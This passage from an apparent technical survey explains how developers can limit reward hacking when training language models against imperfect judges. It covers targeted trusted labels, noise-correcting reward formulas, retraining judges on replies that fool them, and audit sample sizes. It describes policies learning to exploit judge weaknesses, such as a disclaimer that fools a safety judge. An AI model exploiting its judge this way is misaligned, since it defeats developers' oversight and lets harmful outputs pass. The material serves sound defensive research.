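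Once the habit has spread, the policy learns only from the trusted steps. In a 500-step run with one trusted step in ten, that leaves 50 useful steps. The judge also becomes useless for monitoring the finished policy, because it passes both right and wrong answers.

Trusted checking takes little effort when the replies are arithmetic, but much more when an expert has to read them. With 256 replies per step, checking one step in ten requires 12,800 trusted verdicts over 500 steps, and checking one in two requires 64,000. An expert who spent a minute on each reply would need about 213 hours for the first and 1,067 hours for the second.

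### Choosing which labels to buy

A developer may need fewer trusted labels if it uses them where the judge's mistakes do the most damage. Gupta and Joshi cite *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) as showing that true labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random. The study's details are more complicated than that summary.

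Researchers trained Qwen3 models on maths problems, using the models' own majority answers as the judge. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. When they left out the problems with wrong majority answers, training stayed stable, so those problems were the main cause of the collapse.

Some of the wrong answers mattered more than others. To measure the difference, the researchers calculated each reply's advantage twice, once with the true answer (A) and once with the majority answer (Ã):

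gap = √(sum of (A − Ã)² over the group)

Suppose a model gives eight replies: two are correct, three share the same wrong answer and three are scattered. Majority voting rewards the three matching wrong replies and penalises the two correct ones, so the gap between its training signal and the true label's is 4.81. If none of the eight replies is correct, the gap is 2.83, because the true label would give every reply the same reward and the model would learn nothing from it. A label is therefore most useful when the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a wrong one more often.

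Calculating the gap requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers on labels they already had. One estimated whether the majority answer was right, and the other estimated the gap. Their method, CARE, kept the majority answers that looked most reliable, obtained true labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, and dropped the rest.

The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

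| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels, largest true gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

These are the best scores from each run, so they don't show any later collapse. Random labels made almost no difference to the scores. Choosing labels by their true gaps helped the two larger models but not the smallest.

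CARE did better than choosing by the true gap, so its success can't come from targeting alone. It also removed doubtful majority answers, while the runs in the two rows above it kept them. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the 20% of true labels, every selection method they tested did better than it had with the majority answers included. Part of the benefit therefore came from discarding bad labels, which requires no extra checking.

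The 20% figure may not carry over to safety training. In maths, one true answer is enough to score every reply to a problem, but an expert who judges a prompt harmful still has to read each of the eight replies to it. CARE can also miss a mistake when the majority answer to some kind of problem looks reliable but is wrong, because it keeps that answer without getting the label that would reveal the mistake. A developer who targets labels this way still needs some random checks.

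### Correcting rewards for known error rates

A developer can also use trusted checks to measure the judge's error rates, then use those rates to correct all of its verdicts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived two such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The backward correction from label-noise theory replaces each reward r with (r − α)/J, so it requires both error rates. In the running example (α = 0.30, β = 0.05), a pass becomes 1.08 and a fail becomes −0.46, so good replies average 1 and bad ones average 0.

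The forward correction reweights each reply's contribution to the update, and it needs only β. One pair of weights that works is β for a pass and β − 1 for a fail:

good reply's average weight = (1 − β)β + β(β − 1) = 0

bad reply's average weight = αβ + (1 − α)(β − 1) = −J

In the running example, a pass has a weight of 0.05 and a fail −0.95. On average, training then neither encourages nor discourages good replies, and it discourages bad ones with strength 0.65. The false accept rate changes the strength of this effect but not its direction, so the developer doesn't need to know it. Egashira and colleagues say the correction effectively changes the learning rate, which fits the theory that random errors only slow training.

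Cai and colleagues estimate β during training by having a small language model recheck some of a rule-based checker's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the two corrections raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Rechecking rejections can't reveal false accepts, which are the errors a policy is most likely to exploit.

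The backward correction requires more labels. El Mansouri and colleagues give the number of good replies, and also of bad replies, that guarantees an estimate of J within a relative error δ:

number of each ≥ (2/(δ²J²)) × ln(4/η)

Here η is the accepted chance of missing the target. For J = 0.65, keeping the error to at most 10% with 95% confidence requires about 2,070 good replies and 2,070 bad ones. For J = 0.2, it requires about 21,900 of each. The formula is conservative, and the actual error with smaller samples is usually below its bound. The researchers used 747 of each, which guaranteed errors of at most about 18.4% for one reward model and 23.5% for another.

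The bad replies were correct answers that had been altered, for instance by changing the numbers. A judge may catch these alterations more easily than a policy's own mistakes, in which case the estimate of α would be too low. The correction also helped little when J was small. For a code reward model with α = 0.53 and β = 0.233, J was about 0.24, and the correction raised one policy's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%.

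Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every prompt. When Zhu and Kang trained with half the answer keys wrong, the forward correction did no better than plain GRPO, even with the true error rates. With β = 0.5, a pass has a weight of +0.5 and a fail has −0.5. On a question with a wrong key, the correct reply fails and gets −0.5, while the model's usual mistake gets +0.5. The correction changes the size of the update but uses no information about which questions need their rewards reversed.

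It also failed on human errors. With the faulty database questions described earlier, models trained with the correction were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on repaired answers, and one did significantly worse than with plain GRPO. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a policy can exploit.

### Retraining the judge

A developer can instead search for replies that fool the judge, label them correctly and retrain the judge on them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge this way and used it to supply GRPO rewards. Over ten runs, the average number of false accepts during training fell from 655 to 42. A few very bad runs inflate the first average, but the median also fell, from 168 to 40. Retraining also prevented all eight of the collapses that false accepts had caused on two datasets.

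When the researchers searched again, they found new inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The training experiments used only one pairing of policy and judge. Another project reduced false accepts on a known set of tricks to 0.1%, but tested its judge only on fixed replies, not during reinforcement learning.

Even incomplete retraining can make a weakness harder for a policy to find. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a policy exploited a pattern only if the pattern appeared in at least 0.75% of replies, assuming the judge always passed it. If the same threshold held here, a pattern that the judge passes 31% of the time would need to appear in about 2.4% of replies, and one that it passes 8.75% of the time would need to appear in about 8.6%.

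Retraining is cheapest when a few faults cause most of the errors. In one study of programming tasks, described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers checked 16 programs per task to find the tests that passed wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrong passes. For a safety judge, the equivalent would be to find the topics or languages where it errs most and pay for expert labels there.

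### How many outputs to audit

All of these remedies depend on finding the judge's mistakes, and a developer also needs to know whether the remedy worked. The developer can do both with an audit, in which a trusted source rechecks a sample of the judge's verdicts.

Suppose an expert checks n randomly chosen outputs that the judge accepted and finds no errors. If the true share of errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes the chance 5%:

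p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Outputs checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error share |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zhu and Kang used this kind of bound for their own data. They inspected 100 decisions by the language model that was filtering their answer keys, found no errors, and concluded that its error rate was at most 3%.

A random sample of 300 outputs gives little information about rare topics. If a topic makes up 5% of traffic, only about 15 of the 300 outputs will concern it. Even if all 15 are correct, up to 18% of the accepted outputs on that topic could be wrong. To lower that bound to 1%, the expert has to check about 300 outputs on that topic alone. A random sample would need about 6,000 outputs to include that many, so sampling the topic separately takes much less checking.

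Checking 20 topics this way takes 6,000 verdicts, or 100 hours at a minute each. With 20 bounds, there is a good chance that at least one is wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them, the developer needs to check about 600 outputs per topic, which takes 200 hours in total.

To estimate α, the share of bad replies that the judge passes, the expert must check rejected replies as well as accepted ones. An audit of accepted replies alone measures only what share of those are bad. Suppose the running example's judge reads 1,000 replies, of which 10 are bad, and passes three of the bad replies and about 940 good ones. It has missed 30% of the bad replies, but only 0.3% of the accepted replies are bad. At that rate, a sample of 300 accepted replies would contain no bad ones almost four times in ten.

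### When to audit, and what to keep out of training

An audit's results apply only to the policy that wrote the audited outputs. In the earlier example of a judge fooled by an opening disclaimer, an audit of the starting model would find almost nothing wrong, even though training can raise α to 1. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

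Two audits may be too few. In one surveyed study, policies that found an exploit converged on it within about 170 steps. Checking 300 outputs every 50 steps would give several chances to notice the exploit before then. Over 500 steps, that takes 3,000 verdicts, or 50 hours of checking.

An early audit can still help a developer choose between set-ups. Zhou ranks them by α × (1 − accuracy), measured before training, because a judge can overrate only wrong answers. Qwen3-4B judging its own short answers scored 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers more strictly, with α = 0.13, and its pass rate drifted less from its true accuracy. The score predicts which set-ups are most at risk, but not how bad the damage will be.

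Zhou's experiments also show why audit labels should stay out of training. Zhou checked the policy's answers against correct solutions that the judge never saw and that never affected a reward. When the judge's pass rate rose and accuracy didn't, the judge had to be overrating the policy. If the same labels had supplied rewards, the policy could have learned those answers, and the audit would no longer have shown how well it did on other problems.

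Audit results can also influence training less directly. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a policy, each with 1% errors among its accepted outputs, and audits 300 accepted outputs from each. Each version has about a 5% chance of showing no errors in its audit, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is about 63%. If the developer picks a version because its audit found no errors, that audit will make it look safer than it is. Auditing a fresh sample from the chosen version fixes this. Likewise, a developer who retrains the judge on mistakes found in an audit needs new outputs to test it on.

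### When the trusted source is wrong too

Human labels can be very unreliable. Most of the database answers that Zhu and Kang checked were wrong, and 161 of the 498 questions in their test set had needed corrections. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection of human judgments on mathematical reasoning. Zhou cites research showing that people, like models, sometimes prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, and that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead its evaluators.

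An imperfect expert can still improve on a judge if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the judge passes 30 of 100 harmful replies, and two experts each recheck those 30. The first expert would miss 10 of the 100, but all 10 also fooled the judge, so this expert catches 20 of the 30. The second expert would miss 20 of the 100, independently of the judge, and so catches 24 of the 30 despite being less accurate overall.

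Shared mistakes weaken an audit in the same way. If the expert misses 20% of the bad outputs that the judge accepted, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of about 1.2% instead of 1%, and if the expert misses 80%, the bound is about 5%. If the expert misses all of them, the audit gives no bound, however many outputs it covers. Mixing the expert's verdicts into the rewards wouldn't help either, because the policy would earn full reward from both the judge and the expert.

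False alarms cause a smaller problem. An expert who wrongly flags 2% of good outputs would report about six errors in a perfect sample of 300, so a second person needs to review whatever the first one flags. Zhu and Kang had one researcher correct each database question and another verify the correction. They needed a third researcher to settle disagreements on only two of the 600 questions.

Such close agreement doesn't prove that the researchers were right, since two people with the same training may overlook the same thing. A developer can test for shared oversights by mixing replies with known faults into the ones that experts review. Evidence of those faults has to come from a source independent of both the judge and the experts, such as a program's actual output or a documented case of harm. It also helps to hide the judge's verdict from the experts and to have them write down what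 an acceptable reply must contain before they read one.
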